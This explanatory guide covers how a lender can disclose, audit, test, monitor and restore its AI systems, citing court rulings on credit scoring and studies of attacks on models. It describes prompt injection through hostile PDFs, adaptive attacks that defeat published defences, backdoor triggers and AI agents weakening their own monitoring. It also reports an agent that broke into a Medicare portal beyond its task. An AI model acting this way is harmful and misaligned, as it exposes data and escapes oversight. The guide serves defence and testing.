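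The study also gives a reason for openness. Earlier tests had used only undefended surrogates. On CIFAR-10, the strongest attack on defended models raised error by 4.61 points with an undefended surrogate and by 17.19 points with a defended one. Fenaux and colleagues could discover this difference because other researchers had published their defended models, though attackers can download the same models.

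### What image classifiers don't show about a lender

All these figures concern a single yes-or-no fact. Nobody in the study learned a filter's settings or a model's weights, which would help an attacker much more. The attacker also had only one attempt and saw no reply, whereas someone attacking the lender's assistant can send a new PDF every day and adapt it to the answers. The percentage of misclassified pictures also doesn't measure the harm from a leaked personnel file. The study is good evidence that disclosing the existence of a defence does little to help attackers, but it provides very little evidence about the effect of publishing how the defence works.

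Random mixing doesn't suit credit scoring either, because two identical applicants could get different decisions. The lender could instead randomise its checks and announce that loan officers compare the payslip with bank statements in one application out of 20. A fraudster who submits ten false applications then has a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of meeting at least one check, and knowing the rate doesn't help him avoid one. A computer should pick the applications, because loan officers might pick in a predictable pattern.

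For everything else, the lender can ask how long it would take to replace a defence if the details leaked. It can change a filter's threshold in an hour, so the threshold is worth keeping secret, and the lender could recover from a leak. If the lender relies only on secrecy about how the score treats second incomes to prevent fraud, it needs a better defence.

### What a rejected applicant can demand

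The law limits how much a lender can keep from applicants. The leading case, C-203/22, began when an Austrian mobile phone company refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman identified as CK. According to the Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the company relied on an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet. The agency told CK little about how it had reached the result and argued that the rest was a trade secret. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the agency had broken the GDPR, but Vienna's city authorities declined to enforce the ruling, so CK sued again. An expert appointed by the second court thought she should receive the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and a list of scores covering a year.

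In February 2025, the EU's highest court chose a less technical standard. It ruled that a person subject to an automated decision can demand a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles the firm actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is enough. The Austrian court could accept an explanation that told the claimant, CK, how far different data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation.

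A firm that believes the explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data must give that material to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the applicant may see. The Court of Justice also ruled out national laws that generally deny access if it would reveal a trade secret, as Austria's did.

This right covers decisions made solely by automated means that have legal or similarly serious effects. It probably still applies if a loan officer approves whatever the model suggests. In an earlier case, decided in December 2023, the Court held that a credit score can itself be such a decision if a bank relies heavily on it.

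### How German courts have applied the ruling

LG Bayreuth's *Endurteil v. 29.04.2025* (2025), a judgment by a regional court in Bavaria, Germany, ordered a credit-scoring firm to state what each score would have been without each item of data. If leaving out any one of several similar items made no difference, the firm had to leave them all out together and report that result. Such a report reveals nearly as much as a full list of each item's contribution to the score.

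On 21 October 2026, Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled in four cases against SCHUFA, a large German credit agency, on how much the agency must explain about its scores. *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes a claimant whose estimated probability of paying ranged from 2.13% to 22.43% in scores SCHUFA sent to the same bank on different occasions, without explaining the difference. The court held that where a score largely determines a company's decision, the agency must explain how it rated each type of data and how it weighed the types against each other. Grades from "++" to "–" aren't enough, and the agency must address anything obviously puzzling, such as widely differing scores. It can't refuse by making a general claim of trade secrecy. But the GDPR doesn't entitle applicants to an explanation of how scientifically sound the scoring model is.

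SCHUFA still formally won all four appeals (Rijo, 2026, *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court*). The cases return to a court in Dresden, which had not checked whether the scores had harmed the claimants. Harm should now be easier to prove. If SCHUFA sent a company someone's score and the company turned that person down soon afterwards, courts will presume the score was decisive unless SCHUFA can cast doubt on this.

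Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, welcomes the presumption but objects that people can learn how the scoring works only after they have been refused a loan or a flat because of it. This is a good objection for applicants who want to correct a problem in advance. It is also a reason to have auditors examine a scoring system before it rejects anybody.

A new German provision, in force since 20 November, allows some automated decisions based on scores. The Datenschutzkonferenz's *Anwendungsbereich des neuen § 37a BDSG bei Scoring-Sachverhalten* (2026), a position paper from Germany's data protection authorities, stresses that the provision is only an exception to the ban on such decisions, so a firm still needs a separate legal basis for processing the data. The provision also doesn't remove the duty to explain these decisions. According to Pfitzer, the Federal Court held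 that the right to an explanation doesn't depend on whether the automated decision was lawful.

For Marta, reason codes and one rounded target come close to what the EU court described. In Germany the lender should also tell her how it rated her main types of data and roughly how they compare. For example, it could say that repayment history made up about half of her score and income about a third. Those rounded shares reveal much less than 20 exact weights. Until there is a decision in Dresden, nobody can be sure the shares are precise enough.

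### Who gets what

The lender can divide the rest of its disclosures by audience. The table treats it as a provider that also licenses its scoring model to a smaller bank:

| Audience | What the lender discloses | What it withholds |
|---|---|---|
| Public | What each system is for, its known limits, how to report a flaw | Filter settings, the supplier register |
| Rejected applicants | Their reasons, the rough weight of each type of data, one target | Exact weights, other people's data |
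| Staff who use the assistant | How it handles their questions, its likely errors, threats that remain | Working examples of attacks |
| The smaller bank | Test results, data handling, planned changes, a confidential parts list | Other customers' data |
| Auditors and regulators | Logs, access to the model's internals, defence settings, all in confidence | Passwords and keys, personal data they don't need |

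ETSI's standard supports much of this division. It requires operators to tell users where and how a system will use, access and store their data, including whether employees review it or developers retrain models on it. Operators must also explain the system's limitations and likely failures. Developers should share test findings with the firms that operate their systems. The smaller bank needs the failed tests as well as the average result, because it has to decide which applications a person should review.

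ETSI requires developers to tell operators about security threats they can't resolve, and operators to tell users, even if they would rather keep the threats secret. It recommends including detailed descriptions of the risks and what to do about them. If the lender knows that some PDFs can make its assistant give false payment details, it should warn all 2,000 employees and tell them to confirm account numbers by phone, but it doesn't need to circulate an example of such a PDF. An employee might misuse the warning, but without it the other employees would trust the false account number.

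Separate disclosures can also reveal more when combined. A broker might put together the public description, the rough weights in a hundred rejection letters and a test report from the smaller bank. The lender should therefore keep one register of what it has told each audience, and review the whole register before adding to it.

### What an auditor misses by only asking questions

Some firms let auditors submit inputs and read the outputs, but see nothing else. This is enough for some important tests. For example, an auditor could send the scoring model 1,000 pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's age and count how often the decision changes.

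Trying random prompts is a poor way to find a backdoor. If the trigger is three words in a certain order, from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are a trillion possible phrases. An auditor who tried a million of them at random would have a one-in-a-million chance of hitting the right one. With the model's files and provenance records, she could at least scan for a backdoor and trace suspect training data.

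The system's answers also show only how it behaves on the day of the audit. An auditor can't tell from them whether the same model scored applications in March, whether employees overrode it, or whether the assistant has permission to open files that nobody has asked for yet. A dishonest firm could also connect the auditor's account to a better-behaved model. To check for these problems, the auditor needs the logs, the list of permissions and the hash of the model in production.

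CK's case shows how misleading a firm's own account can be. According to the Court of Justice, the Austrian court saw clear signs that the information she was given was wrong. That information suggested that her credit standing was very good, but the actual assessment had led to her being rejected over a payment of €10 a month. Someone who saw only the agency's explanation couldn't have known about this mismatch, but an auditor with the internal record could have compared the two.

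Deeper access makes the auditor another possible source of leaks. To limit this risk, the lender can let her run tests on its own machines without copying the weights, decrypt only the log entries she selects, and end her access when the audit ends. The confidentiality agreement should leave her free to report serious problems to the regulator. ETSI recommends independent security testers with skills relevant to the system, but outsiders can't easily judge independence when the lender pays for the audit. The lender should therefore publish who carried out the audit and who paid for it. It should also publish which version the auditor examined and what access she had, because a statement that she "found no problems" means little if she could only ask questions.

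### A way for outsiders to report flaws

The vulnerability disclosure policy that ETSI requires (provision 5.2.2-4) must be clear and accessible, but its contents are up to the firm. Besides listing the systems that outsiders may test, the lender's policy could cover these points:

- Testers use their own accounts and invented data, and stop as soon as they can see another person's record.
- The lender won't take legal action against anyone who follows the policy.
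- It confirms receipt within two working days and names a person who will handle the report.
- The tester may publish once the lender has fixed the flaw, or after 90 days if it hasn't.

The policy also has to define what counts as a flaw. If a malicious PDF can make the assistant send an email, that is clearly a flaw, even if every program worked as its developers intended. A single wrong answer usually isn't one. A complaint about a loan rejection should go to someone who can review the decision, so the web page needs a separate link for it.

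The 90-day limit is common for ordinary software, but it can be too short for a language model. The lender can't retrain its supplier's model, and the supplier may have no complete fix for prompt injection. But the lender can prevent the resulting harm, for instance by switching off e-mail whenever the assistant has read an outside document. It can make that change in a day and then let the tester publish, even though the model is still vulnerable.

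## Testing the system, setting a pass mark and recovering from failure

Outsiders can report flaws only in a system they can already reach. The lender can find many flaws earlier by writing down what each part of the system must do, how to test it and which result counts as a pass, and then running the tests. It should set the pass marks before the first test, because a team that has just seen a disappointing result will be tempted to call it good enough.

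ETSI's standard requires developers to test systems as part of a security assessment before release, and operators to test them again before deployment. It sets no pass marks, so each firm has to choose its own.

### A test plan for the lender

CEN-CENELEC's draft standard on AI cybersecurity, prEN 18282, has a clause on testing. The contents list includes tests for poisoning resistance, adversarial attacks, confidentiality and exploitation of the model, as well as composite and red-team tests, in which people attack the whole system with its owner's permission. Other headings cover when to test, what to assume about an attacker's knowledge, and acceptance criteria, or pass marks.

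The table matches the lender's tests to the closest type in the draft. The pass marks are examples.

| Property | Test | Pass mark | Type in the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only approved models run | Change one byte in a copy of the payslip reader's model file and try to load it | The server refuses the file and alerts the security team within a minute | Poisoning resistance |
| Linked borrowers can't distort training | Add 200 invented loans from linked borrowers to a copy of the data | No more than 20 get through | Poisoning resistance |
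| Scores are stable | Change monthly income by €10 in 1,000 past applications | No score moves by more than one point | Adversarial |
| Hostile text does no harm | Hide 300 different instructions in supplier PDFs | No data leaves the company and no unapproved action runs | Adversarial |
| Documents stay confidential | Ask for a planted marker document in 300 ways from a clerk's account | The clerk never receives the marker | Confidentiality |
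| Explanations are limited | Request a fourth explanation within a month | The website refuses | Model exploitation |
| Explanations are true | Raise income to the stated target in 200 rejected applications | The model approves all 200 | None |
| The log is intact | Delete one entry from a copy of the log | The nightly check reports the gap | None |
| A newcomer can reconstruct an incident | Hand over the log of a staged incident | The newcomer names the hostile document, the recipient and the approver within two hours | None |
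| The defences work together | Let outside testers try for two weeks to get the marker out by any route | They never obtain it, and the security team notices them within a day | Composite and red-team |

The marker document contains an invented phrase that appears nowhere else, so a text search of answers, e-mails and cached results shows whether it has leaked. But the test would also pass if the search engine were broken and returned nothing to anyone, so it should also check that an HR manager can retrieve the document. The other tests need similar controls. The server must load the unaltered model file, and the nightly check must raise no alarm about an unaltered log.

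The person who reconstructs the incident should be new to the system, because its developers would fill gaps in the log from memory. If the newcomer can't tell who approved an e-mail, the log needs another field, even if every developer knows the answer.

The CEN-CENELEC draft accepts that some techniques are not yet mature for every kind of system. A provider may use other measures if it justifies them in its technical documentation. The lender should record its reasons for each pass mark in that documentation too.

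### What 300 trials can show

The model-file test needs only a few runs because the checking program treats the same file the same way every time. A language model may respond differently to the same text each time, so the tests with hostile PDFs and the marker document need many trials.

Suppose each attack succeeds with probability p. The chance that n independent attacks all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. After 300 failures, the 95% upper bound on p is the value at which that chance drops to 5%:

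(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

Zero successful attacks in 300 trials therefore supports the claim that an attack succeeds at most about 1% of the time. For n trials with no successful attacks, 3/n is a good approximation of this upper bound. One successful attack in 300 trials raises the bound to about 1.6%.

A 1% chance per attempt is high if the attacker can keep trying. Over 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%.

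The lender can set the pass mark by working backwards from the risk it accepts. If it expects 50 hostile PDFs a year and accepts a 5% chance that at least one succeeds, each may succeed at most 0.1% of the time. To support that figure, the lender needs about 3,000 trials with no successful attack. For a much smaller risk, testing becomes impractical, and the lender has to rely on fixed rules outside the model, such as allowing e-mail only to registered suppliers.

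Chance also affects which systems pass. A system with a true rate of 0.1% has a 26% chance of failing a test that allows no successes in 300 trials, while one with a rate of 0.5% has a 22% chance of passing. Repeating the test until the system passes makes a misleading pass more likely. A system with a 1% rate has a 4.9% chance of passing a single round, but a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten. The plan should therefore require the team to find and fix the cause of a failure before testing again, and to report every round.

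These figures hold only if the trials are independent. If the 300 PDFs contain ten attacks in 30 wordings each, and all the wordings of an attack succeed or fail together, the lender has effectively run ten trials, and the upper bound rises from 1% to 26%.

### Attackers who learn from failure

A real attacker sees what failed, changes it and tries again, so testing against a fixed list of attacks can make a defence look much stronger than it is.

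Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, adapted their attacks to each of 12 published defences against prompt injection and against users who try to make a model break its rules. In the original evaluations of most of these defences, attackers' success rates were near zero. The adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. Two defences that rely on how the prompt is written let through as few as 1% of a standard set of attacks, but over 95% of the adapted ones. In a separate competition with more than 500 participants, people defeated the defences in every scenario, whereas the fixed attacks succeeded in none.

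Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers large amounts of computing power to find out whether a defence could be broken, not how much effort it would take. An ordinary fraudster may give up sooner, and models have improved since the study. But when Anthropic tested an automated attacker against Claude Fable 5.1 with extra filters, the attacker still had a 2.05% success rate. At that rate, 100 independent attempts would have an 87% chance of producing at least one success.

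The lender should therefore use its 300 PDFs to catch obvious weaknesses, then hire testers to attack the assistant, adapting their methods as they go. It should tell them how the defences work, since a former employee might know that too. If the attacks fail, the lender should report the result as "four testers found no way through in 80 hours", which can't be converted into a percentage.

The pass mark should also depend on whether an attack causes harm, rather than on whether the model follows the attacker's instructions. If text in a PDF leads the assistant to propose an e-mail to a stranger and the broker blocks it, the lender passes the test. The lender should still record how often the model follows such instructions, because a sudden rise would show that the broker had become the only working defence.

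### Defences that weaken each other

Testing defences separately can miss conflicts between them. Sharma, Torres-Arias and colleagues (2026), in *Landseer*, looked for such conflicts in machine-learning models. They surveyed 35 published defences, managed to build 11 into a common test system and ran more than 700 combinations. They counted a pair as conflicting if combining the two defences worsened at least one measure by more than 2%.

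Of the 15 pairs compared with earlier research, eight conflicted. Differentially private training conflicted with a later step that makes a model more resistant to manipulated inputs, but not with explaining the model's decisions. Training on manipulated inputs made explanations less accurate. Defences applied before or during training interfered with others in more than 95% of combinations. In some combinations, removing suspicious training data worked better before adding a watermark (a hidden mark of ownership) than after.

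Some combinations helped. Removing suspicious data before training on manipulated inputs greatly improved the measures for both defences.

These results come from one small image model and one collection of pictures. Sharma and colleagues left out four defences designed for tables of data, the kind a credit-scoring model uses. They also treat differences of up to 3% as normal variation between runs, so some conflicts just above the 2% threshold may be due to chance. The lender therefore can't use the study to decide which defences to combine, but the study is a good reason to repeat the tests with all the defences switched on.

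Similar conflicts can occur outside the model. If the filter that redacts personal data from the log removes an e-mail recipient, the newcomer can no longer reconstruct the incident. To find the cause of such a failure, the lender can switch off one defence at a time in a test copy. With six defences, that takes seven runs, including one with everything on, while testing every combination would take 64. Seven runs can miss a conflict among several defences, so the lender should try more combinations if the cause remains unclear.

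### Watching the system after release

ETSI recommends that operators analyse their logs for anomalies and monitor performance for both sudden and gradual changes. The lender could watch these signals:

- how many of the assistant's messages the broker blocks or holds each day
- how often the payslip reader's income figure differs from the bank statements
- the share of loan applications that the model approves, overall and for groups such as younger applicants
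- the exact model version named in the supplier's replies
- any use of the fake keys planted in requests

For the first signal, suppose the broker normally blocks 12 messages a day. If blocks occur independently, 25 or more in one day would happen by chance about once in four years, so 25 is a reasonable alarm level. Real blocks often come in clusters, for instance when a supplier changes its e-mail address, so the lender should adjust the level after a few months.

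Gradual changes are harder to notice. If the approval rate rises by half a percentage point a month, no month looks unusual, but after a year it has risen by six points. The program should compare each month's approval rate with the rate at release as well as with the previous month's. A change isn't proof of an attack, since applicants' finances may have improved.

AI agents have already weakened their own monitoring, so the monitors need separate accounts and permissions that the assistant can't use or change. If a monitor stops reporting, the lender should treat that as an alarm.

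### Testing again after each update

ETSI recommends that developers treat a major update as a new version and repeat the security tests. Small changes to the assistant can matter as much as a new model. A new tool can give hostile text a new way to cause harm, and a new document folder can contain files with the wrong permissions. The lender should run the automated tests after every change to the model, prompt, tools, permissions or document sources, and bring back the human testers for major changes.

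The supplier may update the assistant's model without asking the lender. ETSI recommends that developers offer customers preview access and versioned interfaces, which let a customer keep using one version while testing the next. The lender should request a dated version by name and ask how long the supplier will keep it available. ETSI also requires operators to tell users before updating a model, so the lender has to notify its 2,000 employees in advance.

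Once developers have fixed the assistant against 300 known PDFs, passing the same test again shows that the repairs still work, but gives little evidence of how the assistant would handle new attacks. The lender should keep some attacks hidden from the developers and replace them regularly.

### Stopping the system and restoring it

In TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026), the engineer Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata warns that an agent can make one mistake and then worsen it with further actions. The lender should therefore stop the assistant before trying to find out what went wrong:

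1. **Stop.** A switch at the broker blocks every tool and holds e-mails that are waiting to go out. The assistant can't operate the switch, and anyone on call may use it without asking a manager.
2. **Revoke.** Administrators cancel the keys that the assistant and broker could have exposed, along with any open login sessions, and issue new ones.
3. **Copy.** Investigators save the current model files, prompts, settings, document store and logs.
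4. **Restore.** The release program installs the last set of components known to be good.
5. **Retest.** The team repeats the relevant tests and adds one based on the incident before switching the tools back on.

During a drill, the lender should try an old key and confirm that it no longer works. The lender can also time the stop switch, with a pass mark of 60 seconds from confirmation of the alarm to the last action.

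The scoring system needs a fallback, or staff will be reluctant to stop it. If the lender receives 400 applications a day and its loan officers can assess only 100 by hand, the backlog grows by 300 each day the system is off. An earlier approved model could handle simple applications in the meantime, provided the fault doesn't affect it too.

The lender should save the model version, prompt, settings and permissions as one numbered release. An old prompt may not work safely with a newer model, so restoring each part separately could create a combination that nobody has tested.

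The document store is the hardest part to restore. Suppose a hostile PDF arrived on 3 March and the lender noticed it on 20 March. Restoring a backup from 19 March would bring the PDF back. Restoring one from 2 March would remove it, but would also lose 18 days of legitimate documents. It would bring back files that the lender has since erased at someone's request, and the old permissions of employees who have changed jobs. If the log shows that only one document was hostile, it's better to delete that document with its embeddings and cached answers. If the lender can't tell which documents an intruder changed, it should restore the older backup, repeat the erasures, apply current permissions and check the newer documents before adding them.

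ETSI requires developers and operators to create, test and maintain incident and recovery plans, and requires operators to adapt their disaster plans to attacks on AI. It only recommends that they be able to restore the system to a known good state. A recovery plan is of little use without that ability, so the lender should treat it as a requirement too and rehearse a full restoration at least once a year.

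### Reporting deadlines

The GDPR and the AI Act have different triggers and deadlines, and one incident can fall under both:

| Law and event | Who must hear | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR: a personal data breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | Data protection authority | 72 hours after the firm becomes aware |
| GDPR: a breach likely to put people at high risk | The people affected, with some exceptions | Without undue delay |
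| AI Act: a serious incident involving a high-risk system | Market surveillance authority | 15 days after awareness |
| AI Act: a death | Market surveillance authority | 10 days |
| AI Act: a widespread infringement, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Market surveillance authority | 2 days |

The AI Act's reporting deadlines, which The Art of Service's *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.73* summarises, are upper limits. The provider must report as soon as it has established that the AI system caused, or probably caused, the incident. Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, so it is likely to matter to the lender from 2 December 2027, when the high-risk rules start to apply to credit scoring. A scoring fault that illegally discriminated against applicants in several countries could count as a widespread infringement, which the provider would have to report within two days.

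According to RGPD's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents*, the 15-day reporting period can start when the deployer becomes aware of the incident. If the smaller bank that licenses the lender's scoring model discovers a serious incident and waits ten days to tell the lender, the lender may have only five days left to report it. The contract should require the bank to call the same day.

The GDPR's 72-hour deadline includes weekends, so a lender that discovers a breach at 4 p.m. on Friday has until 4 p.m. on Monday to report it. An EU proposal would extend the deadline to 96 hours, according to Bright Defense's *EU Digital Omnibus Seeks 96-Hour GDPR Breach Deadline*. Prighter, a privacy compliance firm, explains that companies would then have to notify authorities only of breaches likely to put people at high risk. This proposal is separate from the amendment that postponed parts of the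 AI Act. Until it becomes law, the lender should plan for 72 hours.

A firm can report an incident before it finishes investigating. The GDPR allows it to supply information in stages, and the law firm Latham & Watkins notes that Article 73 of the EU AI Act allows an incomplete first report. Latham & Watkins also describes draft European Commission guidance that forbids providers to make changes to a system during an investigation that could affect the analysis without first telling the authorities. The lender should therefore keep the saved copy unchanged and tell the authority before it restores the scoring model.

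Some serious failures fall under neither law. If the staff assistant sent a competitor a secret business plan containing no personal data, the GDPR wouldn't apply, and neither would Article 73, because the assistant isn't high-risk. The lender needs its own rules for such cases, including which customers or suppliers to inform.

### How the Medicare warning arrived late

In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent with the task of researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from documents tabled in parliament:

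| Date in Australia | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal and retrieves public and non-public data |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the breach after reviewing old runs |
| 10 September, 2.42 a.m. | OpenAI e-mails Services Australia, the agency responsible, at an address for tips from the public |
| 11 September, 2.12 p.m. | The agency's security team finds the e-mail in a daily check |
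| 15 September | The team confirms the vulnerability |

The Prime Minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the e-mail. OpenAI told the agency that it had found no evidence of access to patients' records or other personal information, so a 72-hour limit like the GDPR's might not have applied. The limit is still a useful comparison, because OpenAI waited at least 29 days after documenting the breach.

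According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI had intended to send a detailed account after finishing its investigation, and later said it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. OpenAI apologised for the breach and its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

Like OpenAI, Services Australia reported many data breaches late. iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* describes an audit of 165 breaches that the agency had reported to Australia's privacy regulator. The agency reported 117 of them 50 or more days after becoming aware of them.

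The longest delay in the Medicare case came before any reporting deadline would have started. For up to 54 of the 83 days before the e-mail, OpenAI had not documented the breach. A legal deadline that starts when a firm becomes aware of an incident doesn't make the firm look for incidents, so the lender's daily monitoring matters as much as its reporting procedure.

If an incident affects another organisation, the lender should send it a first warning within 24 hours, even if the lender can say only which system its assistant reached and when. It should phone a named security contact as well as send an e-mail, and keep trying until someone confirms receipt. To test its own inbox, the lender can send a realistic warning there at 11 p.m. on a Friday. It passes if someone with access to the stop switch reads the warning by 3 a.m.
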